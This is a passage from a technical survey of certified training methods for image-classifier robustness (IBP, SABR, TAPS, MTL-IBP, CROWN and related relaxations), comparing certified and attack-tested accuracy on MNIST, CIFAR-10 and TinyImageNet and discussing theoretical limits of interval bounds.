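SABR applies IBP to a smaller region. It runs PGD to find a bad input, then passes only a small box near that input through the network. The box has radius λε, where λ is a fraction chosen by the developers. In CTBench, the best values of λ ranged from 0.1 for CIFAR-10 with a small ε to 0.8 for MNIST with a large ε. In the example f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), a box with λ = 0.2 has a width of 0.2, and IBP gives the fairly tight interval [0.8, 1.2]. However, this interval doesn't bound the output on the other 80% of the input range.

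TAPS applies IBP only to the first part of the network. IBP passes the full region through these layers to produce a box containing every possible intermediate value. PGD then searches this box for the values that cause the worst output from the remaining layers. The estimate can be too high because the box may contain values that no image in the region can produce, and too low because the search may miss the worst values in the box. These errors partly cancel. A variant called STAPS starts from SABR's smaller box.

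MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of two losses:

(1 − τ) × (loss at the input PGD finds) + τ × (IBP loss).

For small regions, the best weight on the IBP loss was 0.02 for MNIST with ε = 0.1 and 0.01 for CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255. For larger regions, it was 0.5.

None of these mixed losses is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose that for one image PGD finds a loss of 0.1, the true worst-case loss is 3 and the IBP loss is 5. With τ = 0.02, the MTL-IBP loss is 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 5 ≈ 0.2. An upper bound of 0.2 would prove the rule. But a true loss of 3 means the correct class has a probability of only about 5% somewhere in the region, so with ten classes, another class must have a higher probability there.

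De Palma notes that losses of this kind range continuously from the attack's lower bound to the IBP upper bound as the weight changes. The developers choose the weight that gives the best final network, then rely on a separate verifier for the proof.

### Results on MNIST

Mao, Balauca and Vechev used CNN7, a seven-layer network with more than 10 million parameters, and allowed the verifier up to 1,000 seconds per image. They tested the adversarially trained networks with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and the others with a combination of PGD and the verifier's search for counterexamples.

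The table gives natural accuracy (the share of unmodified test images classified correctly), followed by attack-tested and certified accuracy. PGD and EDAC are adversarial methods, and EDAC adds a gradient step to improve robustness on new images. Ordinary training reached a natural accuracy of 99.50%.

| Largest pixel change | Training | Natural | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
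| 0.1 | PGD | 99.47% | 98.97% | ≈ 0% |
| 0.1 | EDAC | 99.58% | 98.95% | ≈ 0% |
| 0.1 | IBP | 98.87% | 98.27% | 98.26% |
| 0.1 | SABR | 99.08% | 98.47% | 98.40% |
| 0.1 | TAPS | 99.16% | 98.58% | 98.52% |
| 0.1 | MTL-IBP | 99.18% | 98.44% | 98.37% |
| 0.3 | PGD | 99.43% | 93.83% | ≈ 0% |
| 0.3 | EDAC | 99.51% | 95.02% | ≈ 0% |
| 0.3 | IBP | 98.54% | 94.30% | 93.80% |
| 0.3 | SABR | 98.66% | 94.46% | 93.68% |
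| 0.3 | TAPS | 98.56% | 94.66% | 93.95% |
| 0.3 | MTL-IBP | 98.74% | 94.55% | 93.90% |

An image without a certificate may still satisfy the rule, so the near-zero scores do not show that EDAC's network is fragile. For EDAC with a change of 0.1, the true share of images that satisfy the rule could lie almost anywhere between 0% and 98.95%, and it may be higher than for TAPS, though nobody has proved that it is.

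For TAPS, only six of the 10,000 test images remain undecided. The network misclassified 84 images without any change, the attack found a counterexample for another 58, and the verifier proved the rule for 9,852. The main benefit of certified training on MNIST is therefore that a verifier can analyse the network, since resistance to attack hardly differs between the methods.

Mao and colleagues based the figure of "almost 0%" on only the first ten images, and could not verify the adversarially trained networks on any of them. If the verifier could prove the rule for a quarter of all images, it would still fail on all ten images in a random sample about 6% of the time.

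De Palma provides better evidence from similar networks, which he verified on 500 images with a limit of 600 seconds per image. On CIFAR-10, the verifier proved the rule for 1.2% of images when ε was 2/255 and for none when ε was 8/255. On TinyImageNet, a harder collection of photographs, it proved the rule for 17.4% of images. Adversarial training can therefore produce a network for which the rule is provable on a fair number of images, though far fewer than with certified training.

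Adversarially trained networks are harder to verify partly because they have more unstable nodes, which are ReLU nodes that are active for some inputs in the region and inactive for others. A verifier may have to consider both cases. CTBench estimated the number of unstable nodes by sampling 50 inputs from each region, which gives a lower bound. By this estimate, the IBP network had about a third as many as the EDAC network on MNIST with a change of 0.1. For CIFAR-10, CTBench also used IBP to compute upper bounds. The two bounds put the share of unstable nodes between 0.97% and 1.26% in the IBP network, and between 1.53% and 3.42% in the MTL-IBP network.

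### Results on photographs

CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet has larger ones in 200 classes. Ordinary training reached a natural accuracy of 91.27% on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet.

| Dataset and largest pixel change | Training | Natural | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | PGD | 88.67% | 72.41% | ≈ 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | EDAC | 89.18% | 72.42% | ≈ 0% |
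| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 56.10% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% | 65.56% | 63.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | TAPS | 74.44% | 62.62% | 61.27% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 67.69% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | PGD | 78.71% | 35.93% | ≈ 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | EDAC | 78.95% | 42.48% | ≈ 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.48% | 35.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% | 36.11% | 35.34% |
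| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TAPS | 49.96% | 35.69% | 35.25% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 36.02% | 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | PGD | 46.78% | 33.16% | ≈ 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | EDAC | 46.79% | 33.16% | ≈ 0% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% | 19.84% | 19.82% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% | 21.16% | 20.96% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | TAPS | 28.64% | 21.71% | 21.58% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 28.49% | 27.73% |

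Training for provable robustness reduces accuracy much more here than on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 with a change of 8/255, the MTL-IBP network misclassifies almost half of the unmodified images, compared with about a fifth for EDAC. A developer has to choose between a network that is provably robust on 35.41% of images and one that withstands a strong attack on 42.48% but is provably robust on almost none.

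Mixing attacks with bounds greatly improves accuracy when the region is small. On CIFAR-10 with a change of 2/255, MTL-IBP improves on pure IBP by about 11 points in natural accuracy and 8 points in certified accuracy. However, it leaves 328 test images (3.28%) undecided, compared with 11 for IBP. At 8/255, it improves certified accuracy by only 0.13 points.

Some of the apparent progress over IBP also shrank when Mao and colleagues tuned IBP as carefully as its successors in CTBench. On MNIST with a change of 0.3, the best certified accuracy was 0.52 points higher than IBP's in earlier publications and 0.15 points higher in CTBench.

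The methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST with a change of 0.3, 452 of the 10,000 images had no certificate from any of the six certified methods. If the failures had been independent, the expected number would have rounded to zero. With a change of 0.1, there were 93 such images. Mao and colleagues suggest that some images are intrinsically harder than others, so developers who switch from one of these methods to another should not expect to eliminate most of the failures.

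### Teachers, students and new settings

Two papers from 2026 try to combine the accuracy of adversarial training with the provability of certified training. Both use distillation, in which a "student" network learns partly by imitating an already trained "teacher". In both papers, the teacher is an adversarially trained network with the same architecture as the student.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, penalises differences between the student's and teacher's values just before the last layer. On CIFAR-10 with a change of 2/255, one teacher withstood the attack on 73.26% of images and its student on 70.71%. However, the verifier proved the rule for only 1.2% of the 500 images it examined with the teacher, compared with 64.4% with the student. The teacher's features still helped to train a network that could be verified on most of those images.

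Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher's output probabilities instead. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

The student's training loss is (1 − α) × (difference between the teacher's probabilities for the original image and the student's for the attacked image) + α × (IBP loss).

The teacher may help by giving the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 to two classes, the student's scores for them should differ by ln(0.9/0.05) ≈ 2.9. Ordinary adversarial training favours a larger difference, however large it already is.

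In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) test how much of the remaining progress comes from tuning. They point out that every method can trade natural accuracy for certified accuracy, so a comparison of single networks depends on which trade-off the researchers chose. They ran an automated search of 300 training runs for each method and benchmark, and kept the settings for which neither accuracy could improve without lowering the other. The table includes some of these retuned networks.

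| Dataset and largest pixel change | Training | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP in CTBench | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP in CTBench | 54.28% | 35.41% |
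| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR, retuned | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP in CTBench | 35.97% | 27.73% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 27.61% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | AD-CERT | 40.06% | 28.19% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% |
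| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR, retuned | 42.10% | 27.42% |

Melis and colleagues claim the highest certified accuracy for ReLU networks on all of their benchmarks, but on TinyImageNet the retuned MTL-IBP network is about 2.5 points ahead of AD-CERT. On MNIST with a change of 0.3, retuned plain IBP reached 94.00%, slightly above AD-CERT's 93.98%.

Tuning also complicates the comparison between the two distillation methods. Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist in their own setup, with the settings they had chosen for AD-CERT, and it reached a certified accuracy of 59.80% on CIFAR-10 with a change of 2/255. De Palma's average over six runs was 64.43%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that further tuning and a different teacher might reduce the gap.

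Progress has almost stopped for larger regions. On CIFAR-10 with a change of 8/255, AD-CERT's certified accuracy in CTBench is only 0.56 points higher than plain IBP's. The best figure that Melis and colleagues list for this benchmark is 40.39%, from SortNet, whose architecture limits how much the output can change when the input changes and does not use ReLU.

### Why certified training still leaves gaps

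Certified training lowers only an average, so individual failures remain even in the network with the highest certified accuracy in CTBench. That network, trained with TAPS on MNIST, has a certified accuracy of 98.52% when pixels may change by up to 0.1, but it breaks the rule at 142 of the 10,000 test images. It therefore fails verification for an application that can tolerate no violations.

Even if the bound were low enough for every training example, it would prove the rule only inside the cubes around those examples. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, a new image is outside a training image's cube if one colour value in one pixel differs by three brightness levels, and almost every new photograph will differ from every training photograph by much more.

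The usual estimates of how well certified training works on new images are also too optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues report that researchers commonly tune their methods on the same test images used for the final score. They did the same in their own main experiments to keep the results comparable, so the retuned figures in the table have this problem too. When they repeated the search on CIFAR-10, tuning on a fifth of the training images instead of the test images, every method's results were worse for perturbations of 2/255. The difference may partly reflect a smaller training set, if the final networks were not also trained on the images set aside for tuning.

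A certificate also covers only one kind of change. CTBench includes tests on MNIST-C, a version of MNIST with 15 corruptions such as blur, stripes and altered brightness. Certified training helped with many of them, but neither certified nor adversarial training helped with brightness. Changing the brightness can alter many pixels by more than ε while leaving the digit readable. De Palma acknowledges that high certified accuracy does not generally guarantee robustness to other changes, or to the same small changes when the images come from a very different source.

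### A proof for each new input

Defenders of certified training can reply that a system does not need a proof for all possible images in advance, because it can classify each new image and then run a verifier on the cube around it. If the verifier proves that every image in the cube gets the same class, the system has a guarantee for that input, whether or not it resembles the training data.

This check does not require the correct label, and it works even if an attacker has already altered the image. Suppose an attacker changes a clean image x by at most ε per pixel and the system receives the result, x₀. Then x is within ε of x₀ at every pixel, so it lies inside the cube that the verifier examines. If the network assigns the same class to the whole cube, it would have given x that class too, so the attack has not changed the answer.

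The proof shows that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct. A network can give the same wrong answer for an image and every other image in its cube. The share of inputs with a proof can therefore be higher than the certified accuracy, which counts only correct answers.

Speed is a more serious problem. IBP needs only about twice the arithmetic of ordinary classification, because it calculates a centre and a radius for each node instead of a single value. But the best results for SABR and MTL-IBP depend on branch and bound, which De Palma acknowledges is too slow to check each input in a real-time system.

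An experiment by Kaulen and colleagues shows how much these methods depend on slow verification. They retrained networks for CIFAR-10 with a change of 2/255, using settings from earlier papers, and verified them with CROWN, a relaxation that needs no splitting. The next table compares their results with those reported in the original papers.

| Training | Natural | Certified with CROWN | Certified in the original paper |
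|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.35% | 53.21% | 52.85% |
| SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 62.84% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 63.24% |

With the faster verifier, SABR and MTL-IBP lost their lead in certified accuracy to the IBP network, but they still classified unmodified images much more accurately. A developer who plans to check inputs as they arrive should therefore compare training methods using the verifier that the system will run.

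Longer time limits may not justify the extra computation, even in research. For the selected MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 with a change of 2/255, cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image reduced the total verification time from 1,311 hours to 208. The same networks still offered the best trade-offs. Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers should aim for networks that need little compute to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to prove robustness on a few more images.

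The system also needs a plan for inputs without a proof. A photo-sorting service could pass them to a person, but an aircraft cannot wait for a person to decide. Engineers also need to prove global constraints, such as the aircraft rule about an approaching intruder, before take-off, and checking each input as it arrives cannot do that.

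## One MNIST network trained with tighter and looser bounds

Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) lowers accuracy partly because its bounds are so loose, but training with a tighter relaxation can result in lower certified accuracy. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small MNIST network with five relaxations. The tightest, CROWN, certified more than four times as many images as IBP on an ordinarily trained network, averaged over a range of pixel changes. But the network trained with CROWN had a certified accuracy of 70.2%, compared with 86.8% for the network trained with IBP.

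### Five ways to bound a ReLU node

IBP keeps fixed limits for each node. The other four relaxations instead limit each node with linear functions of the nodes before it, then substitute backwards until only the inputs remain, so opposite effects of the same input can cancel.

A linear function describes a ReLU node exactly if the node is always active or always inactive in the region. Unstable nodes need an approximation. If the input z of such a node lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the relaxations bound its output as follows:

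- **IBP and hBox:** between 0 and u. Unlike IBP, hBox treats stable nodes and affine layers exactly.
- **DeepZ:** between the parallel lines λz and λ(z − l), where λ = u/(u − l).
- **CROWN:** below DeepZ's upper line and above a lower line, which is 0 if −l ≥ u and z otherwise.
- **CROWN-IBP (R):** as in CROWN, but with l and u computed by IBP, which takes less time.

"Tighter" usually describes a tendency, not a strict order. Among these five methods, only hBox is provably at least as tight as IBP on every network. Jovanović and colleagues give a small example in their appendix, a network that outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). With both inputs between −1 and 1, the true output range is 0 to 2. IBP bounds each ReLU between 0 and 2, so it bounds the sum between 0 and 4. DeepZ bounds the sum between x₁ and x₁ + 2, because x₂ cancels, which gives a range of −1 to 3. Its upper bound is tighter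 than IBP's, but its lower bound is looser.

### Tightness beside certified accuracy

To measure tightness, Jovanović and colleagues trained the network in the ordinary way and chose 100 values of ε between 0 and 0.07. For each value, they computed the percentage of test images that each relaxation could certify. Tightness is the area under the resulting curve, so a relaxation that certified every image at every ε would score 7.

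They then trained the network with each relaxation and certified it with the same one, allowing pixel changes of up to 0.3.

| Relaxation | Tightness | Natural | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 95.1% | 87.9% | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 93.4% | 84.5% | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 92.5% | 87.0% | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 92.6% | 84.3% | 70.2% |

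The IBP network also withstood the attack on the most images, so its lead is not just a matter of being easier to certify.

The hBox result shows most clearly that the optimiser is the problem. Because hBox is never looser than IBP, it can certify the IBP-trained network on at least 86.8% of images. Training with hBox could therefore have reached 86.8% by finding those weights, but it reached only 83.7%. Jovanović and colleagues proved more generally that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation could never do worse.

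The network also affects which relaxation is tightest. On the IBP-trained network, CROWN certified only 46.7% of images. (The paper lists this figure under DeepZ, but the two columns appear to be swapped, because they otherwise contradict the main results.)

Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. Jovanović and colleagues repeated only the IBP training, with ten random seeds. The reported 86.8% was the best run, and the average was 86.1%. On a second MNIST network, with five fully connected layers, IBP's reported score was 74.0% but its average was 70.7%, almost the same as the 70.5% from a single CROWN-IBP run (R).

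The paradox that looser bounds train better networks also holds mainly for large pixel changes. For changes of up to 0.1, certified accuracy on the original network was 94.6% with IBP, 94.5% with CROWN and 94.9% with DeepZ. On the fully connected network, it was 89.5% with IBP, 91.6% with CROWN and 92.5% with DeepZ.

### Jumps in the training loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the paradox to two properties of the training loss. One is continuity, which means a tiny change in the weights never makes the loss jump. IBP and DeepZ always have continuous bounds, but the other three do not.

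Even a network with one ReLU node can produce a jump. Suppose its output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x is between −1 and 1 and w is the only trainable parameter. For any w up to 1, the lowest output is exactly 1, and IBP finds this bound.

CROWN's lower bound depends on which line it uses. The node's input ranges from w − 1 to w + 1. When w is 0 or slightly below, CROWN uses the line 0, and the bound on the output is 1. When w is slightly above 0, it uses the line x + w, whose lowest value is w − 1, and the bound on the output is w. Increasing w from 0 to 0.01 therefore lowers the bound from 1 to 0.01, although the true minimum stays the same.

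Suppose training tries to raise this lower bound, as it would for the score of the correct class. At w = 0.01, the bound has a slope of 1, so gradient descent increases w and slowly improves the bound. Moving w back to 0 would make the bound jump to 1, but the gradient contains no information about that jump.

### Bends in the training loss

The other property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound becomes as the weights change. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first layer's weights by an amount δ in the direction of the gradient and write each output bound as a ratio of two polynomials in δ. The sensitivity is the highest degree these polynomials can have. It is 1 for IBP and hBox, so their bounds are piecewise linear.

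With DeepZ, even the one-node example has a bound that is curved in w. For w between −1 and 1, DeepZ's slope λ is (w + 1)/2. The lower line falls to λ(w − 1) = (w² − 1)/2, so the bound on the output is (w² + 1)/2 instead of the constant 1. A single quadratic is not a problem, but the next layer's slopes are ratios of such expressions, and the degrees multiply.

For DeepZ and CROWN, Jovanović and colleagues derive an upper limit on the degree of 2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹, where M is the number of nodes per layer and B is the number of hidden layers minus one. With four hidden layers of 400 nodes, the limit is about 1.4 trillion. Functions of high degree can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. However, the limit covers the worst case, and the true degree may be far lower. The paper's plot of sensitivity during training is also based on a version of this formula that counts the layers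 with unstable nodes, not on direct measurements of the loss surface.

### How well the two properties explain the results

IBP is the only one of the five relaxations that is both continuous and insensitive, which fits its lead. The order of the other four fits these properties less well. CROWN-IBP (R) has jumps and high sensitivity, yet it scored 5.6 points higher than DeepZ, which has no jumps. On the fully connected network, with changes of up to 0.3, hBox reached 57.0%, below DeepZ's 64.2%. Jovanović and colleagues acknowledge that the effect of each property is hard to quantify and varies with the setting.

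Another of their experiments gives better evidence that jumps are harmful. They loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU layer. One version always adds ω at both ends. The others add an amount that follows a sawtooth between 0 and ω as the bounds change, and F sets how often it jumps. The table gives average certified accuracy over four runs on the original MNIST network.

| Widening ω | No jumps | Jumps, F = 1 | Jumps, F = 100 | Jumps, F = 1,000 |
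|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.0% | 83.1% | 82.0% | 81.9% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 81.8% | 79.9% | 57.0% |
| 2 | 73.4% | 78.3% | 68.0% | 11.3% |

Every version with jumps is strictly tighter than the version without them at the same ω. The tighter bounds gave better results when there were few jumps, but with many jumps training sometimes failed completely, leaving the network at 11.3%, about what it would score by always answering "1". Tightness cannot explain those failures, so the jumps must have harmed the optimisation. The experiment does not show whether CROWN's jumps are frequent enough to have the same effect.

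Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the existing relaxations, but fixing one property usually made another worse. For example, they removed CROWN's jumps by always using the line z as the lower bound, even for inactive nodes. This made the bounds much looser and lowered certified accuracy. None of their modified relaxations beat IBP.

### When interval bounds become exact

A network can also adapt to loose bounds. Mao, Müller and colleagues measured this adaptation with a ratio τ, the width of the smallest possible output interval divided by the width that IBP computes. IBP is exact when τ is 1 and almost useless when τ is near 0.

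The ratio is easiest to compute for a network without ReLU. With two layers of weights W₁ and W₂, the true output radius is |W₂W₁|ε, while IBP gives |W₂||W₁|ε. Suppose a single input reaches the output by two routes, and the product of the weights is 1 along one route and −0.5 along the other. The true radius is |1 − 0.5|ε = 0.5ε, but IBP adds the absolute values and gives 1.5ε, so τ is one third.

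IBP is exact only if such routes never cancel. This condition also restricts how different pixels can affect different scores. If raising pixel A increases the scores of both "1" and "7", and raising pixel B increases the score of "1", then raising pixel B must also increase the score of "7". The network therefore cannot treat pixel B as evidence for "1" and against "7".

This link applies when none of the weights involved is zero. Setting some weights to zero can avoid it, because a missing route cannot cancel another, but the network then needs enough nodes to keep the remaining routes separate. This may be why wider networks helped in Mao, Müller and colleagues' experiments. In their networks trained with IBP, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell with further depth, but it kept rising with width.

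Before training, a network with random weights and a hidden layer of 500 nodes has a τ of about 0.056, so IBP's interval is about 18 times as wide as the exact interval. τ falls exponentially as layers are added, but IBP training raises it. The next table compares τ with accuracy for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10. COLT is a certified training method that does not use intervals, and IBP-R uses them only as a weak additional penalty. The accuracies for these two methods come from earlier papers.

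| Largest pixel change | Training | τ | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | PGD | 0.001 | 81.2% | not reported |
| 2/255 | COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| 2/255 | IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| 2/255 | IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| 8/255 | PGD | 0.007 | 69.3% | not reported |
| 8/255 | COLT | 0.057 | 51.7% | 26.7% |
| 8/255 | IBP-R | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |
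| 8/255 | SABR | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

Natural accuracy falls as τ rises in both halves of the table. For the smaller change, the IBP network also has the lowest certified accuracy, almost 11 points below IBP-R. For the larger change, the methods with a high τ have the highest certified accuracy. The MNIST experiment showed the same dependence on region size. High exactness seems worth the loss in natural accuracy only when the region is large.

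### Three points that intervals cannot handle

Even ideal weights cannot always make IBP exact. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves this with three inputs on a line: −2, 0 and 2. The network's output must be positive at every point less than 1 away from 0, and negative at every point less than 1 away from −2 or 2. IBP cannot prove this whole rule for any ReLU network, even one that satisfies it.

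One network that satisfies the rule is

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = 1 − |x|.

For inputs between −r and r, IBP gives each ReLU node the range 0 to r, so the output ranges from 1 − 2r to 1. This lower bound is positive only for r below 0.5, so IBP cannot prove that the output is positive when r is 0.5 or more. The true minimum is 1 − r, which is positive for every r below 1.

A different network might work up to 0.9 or 0.99, but none works for every distance below 1. The proof has four steps:

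1. The output is positive just inside −1 and 1 and negative just outside, and it changes continuously, so it must be exactly zero at both points.
2. Since −1 and 1 have the same output, some operation in the network must merge their values. In the example, the two nodes have the values (0, 1) for x = −1 and (1, 0) for x = 1, and adding the pair gives 1 both times.
3. IBP treats the two nodes as independent, so its box also contains points between these pairs, such as (0.5, 0.5), which has the same sum. The box reaches that point before the input interval reaches −1 and 1.
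4. IBP's output range therefore includes zero for some interval strictly inside −1 to 1, and IBP cannot prove that the output is positive there.

Mirman and colleagues extended this to all ReLU networks by checking each type of operation and working backwards through the network.

They also proved a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. The points are now 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels that alternate between −1 and 1, and the network must output exactly the label at each point. For any radius α up to 1, IBP cannot prove the correct sign within α of every point for any such network once there are at least 2/α + 5 points, rounded up. That is nine points for α = 0.5 and 25 for α = 0.1.

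This happens because IBP adds the sizes of slopes that nearly cancel in the real function. One way to fit the labels is a zigzag with a slope of 1 or −1, where each turn needs a node with a slope of size 2. After ten turns, ten such nodes are active, and IBP adds the sizes of their slopes to get about 20. For an input interval of radius 0.1, IBP then gives an output interval of radius about 2, which includes zero because the output at each point is only 1 or −1. Other arrangements of the nodes can delay this problem, but by the theorem, none avoids it.

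Mirman and colleagues argue that their results explain why certified accuracy is so far below ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem gives only limited support for this, because it requires a proof at every distance up to the midpoint between differently labelled points, whereas the image benchmarks fix ε in advance. Earlier work showed that networks suited to interval analysis can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, so for any fixed distance below 1, IBP can prove the three-point rule for some network.

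The theorem does not apply to other verifiers. For 1 − |x|, DeepZ and CROWN bound the two nodes above by (x + r)/2 and (−x + r)/2. These bounds add up to r, so the output is at least 1 − r, which proves the rule for every r below 1. Splitting the input at zero also gives the exact answer.

### Training with tighter relaxations

If jumps and bends in the loss are the main obstacle, smoothing the loss should help. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) replaces the loss at the current weights with its average over random changes to the weights. This average is always continuous, even if the original loss jumps.

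In the one-node example for CROWN, adding noise to w with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives an average bound of about 0.54 at w = 0 and 0.38 at w = 0.05. The gradient at 0.05 now points back towards the higher bound at w = 0. The noise must be large enough to remove bad local optima without flattening the good ones.

Balauca and colleagues' first method, PGPE, estimates the gradient by comparing the loss at pairs of randomly altered weights. The table compares certified accuracy for a small three-layer network after ordinary training and after training with PGPE. They call the tight relaxation DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN. They certified every network with the same complete verifier, so differences between verifiers cannot explain the results.

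| Dataset and largest pixel change | IBP, ordinary | CROWN, ordinary | IBP, PGPE | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With PGPE, CROWN beat IBP in all four settings, partly because PGPE made the IBP networks worse. For the two larger changes, ordinary IBP training gave the best result. The comparison does not isolate the effect of smoothing, because PGPE started from adversarially trained networks.

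PGPE is also slow. Balauca and colleagues used 256 altered copies of the weights per step, which covers only 128 directions. Their second method, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at two altered sets of weights and is up to 40 times faster. On a five-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1.25 million parameters and a change of 2/255, training with CROWN and RGS reached 59.34% certified accuracy, compared with 56.36% for MTL-IBP, and natural accuracy was also about two points higher.

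The success of RGS is weak evidence that jumps cause the paradox. Balauca and colleagues acknowledge that RGS does not provably recover the gradient of the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps. In the one-node example, the slope of CROWN's bound is 0 on one side of the jump and 1 on the other, so averaging the slopes never gives a gradient pointing back towards the higher bound. RGS may help mainly by smoothing out bends.

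In one of these experiments, a tighter relaxation also did well without smoothing. On a smaller five-layer CIFAR-10 network, with changes of up to 2/255, ordinary CROWN training reached 53.16%, compared with 45.36% for IBP. RGS raised the CROWN result to 54.91%, so most of the improvement over plain IBP came from the tighter relaxation.

Balauca and colleagues could not use this approach to train CNN7, the network CTBench uses, because CROWN needs too much computation on it. Their best CIFAR-10 result is therefore still about five points below what MTL-IBP achieves on CNN7.

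### What tighter relaxations can express

Better optimisation would help little if no suitable network existed. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) shows that whether one exists depends on the relaxation. Every convex piecewise-linear function of one input can be computed by some network for which CROWN gives exact bounds, but this is not true of IBP. Multi-neuron relaxations, which bound several ReLU nodes together, can give exact bounds for some network computing any piecewise-linear function of one input, convex or not.

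With two inputs, bounding one node at a time no longer gives the exact bound. The larger of x₁ and x₂ equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and its maximum is 1 for inputs between 0 and 1. IBP gives an upper bound of 2, and the tightest possible relaxation of the single ReLU node gives 1.5. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, obtain the exact bound by also using the value of x₂. Since x₁ is at most 1, the ReLU node's output is at most 1 − x₂, so adding x₂ gives at most 1.

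A 2026 revision of their paper, with proofs checked by the computer program Lean, proves that no fixed convex relaxation is exact for every network unless it treats all the layers together. A convex relaxation includes every point on the line between any two points it contains. Suppose two nodes can take the values (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). The relaxation must still include (1, 1), and a later layer may have its lowest output there. Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved that the resulting error in the bound can be arbitrarily large.

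For any continuous function made of linear pieces, there is a ReLU network that computes it and for which a strong enough multi-neuron relaxation gives exact bounds. The construction adds layers that clip the output to its true minimum and maximum, so building the network requires already knowing the values that a verifier would be trying to compute. The proof shows that a suitable network exists but does not give a practical way to find one.

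Mao, Zhang and Vechev suggest that training with multi-neuron relaxations may be more effective, but leave the algorithms to future work. PGPE could use these relaxations because it does not need their gradients. Balauca and colleagues expect the amount of computation to limit this approach to small networks, such as those for aircraft control. They tested PGPE with α-CROWN, a tighter version of CROWN, on a very small MNIST network. It raised certified accuracy from 85.00% to 85.15%, a difference of 15 test images.

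## Training methods that end in a proof

Some training methods guarantee that the finished network satisfies its constraint. One of them uses a penalty computed from interval bounds, so it resembles a combination of the two approaches that failed in the earlier experiments. In *Training with Hard Constraints*, Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026) divide the whole input domain into small cells, bound the violation in each cell, and add up the bounds. They prove that if the total is exactly zero, the constraint holds at every point of the domain.

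### A loss that proves the constraint at zero

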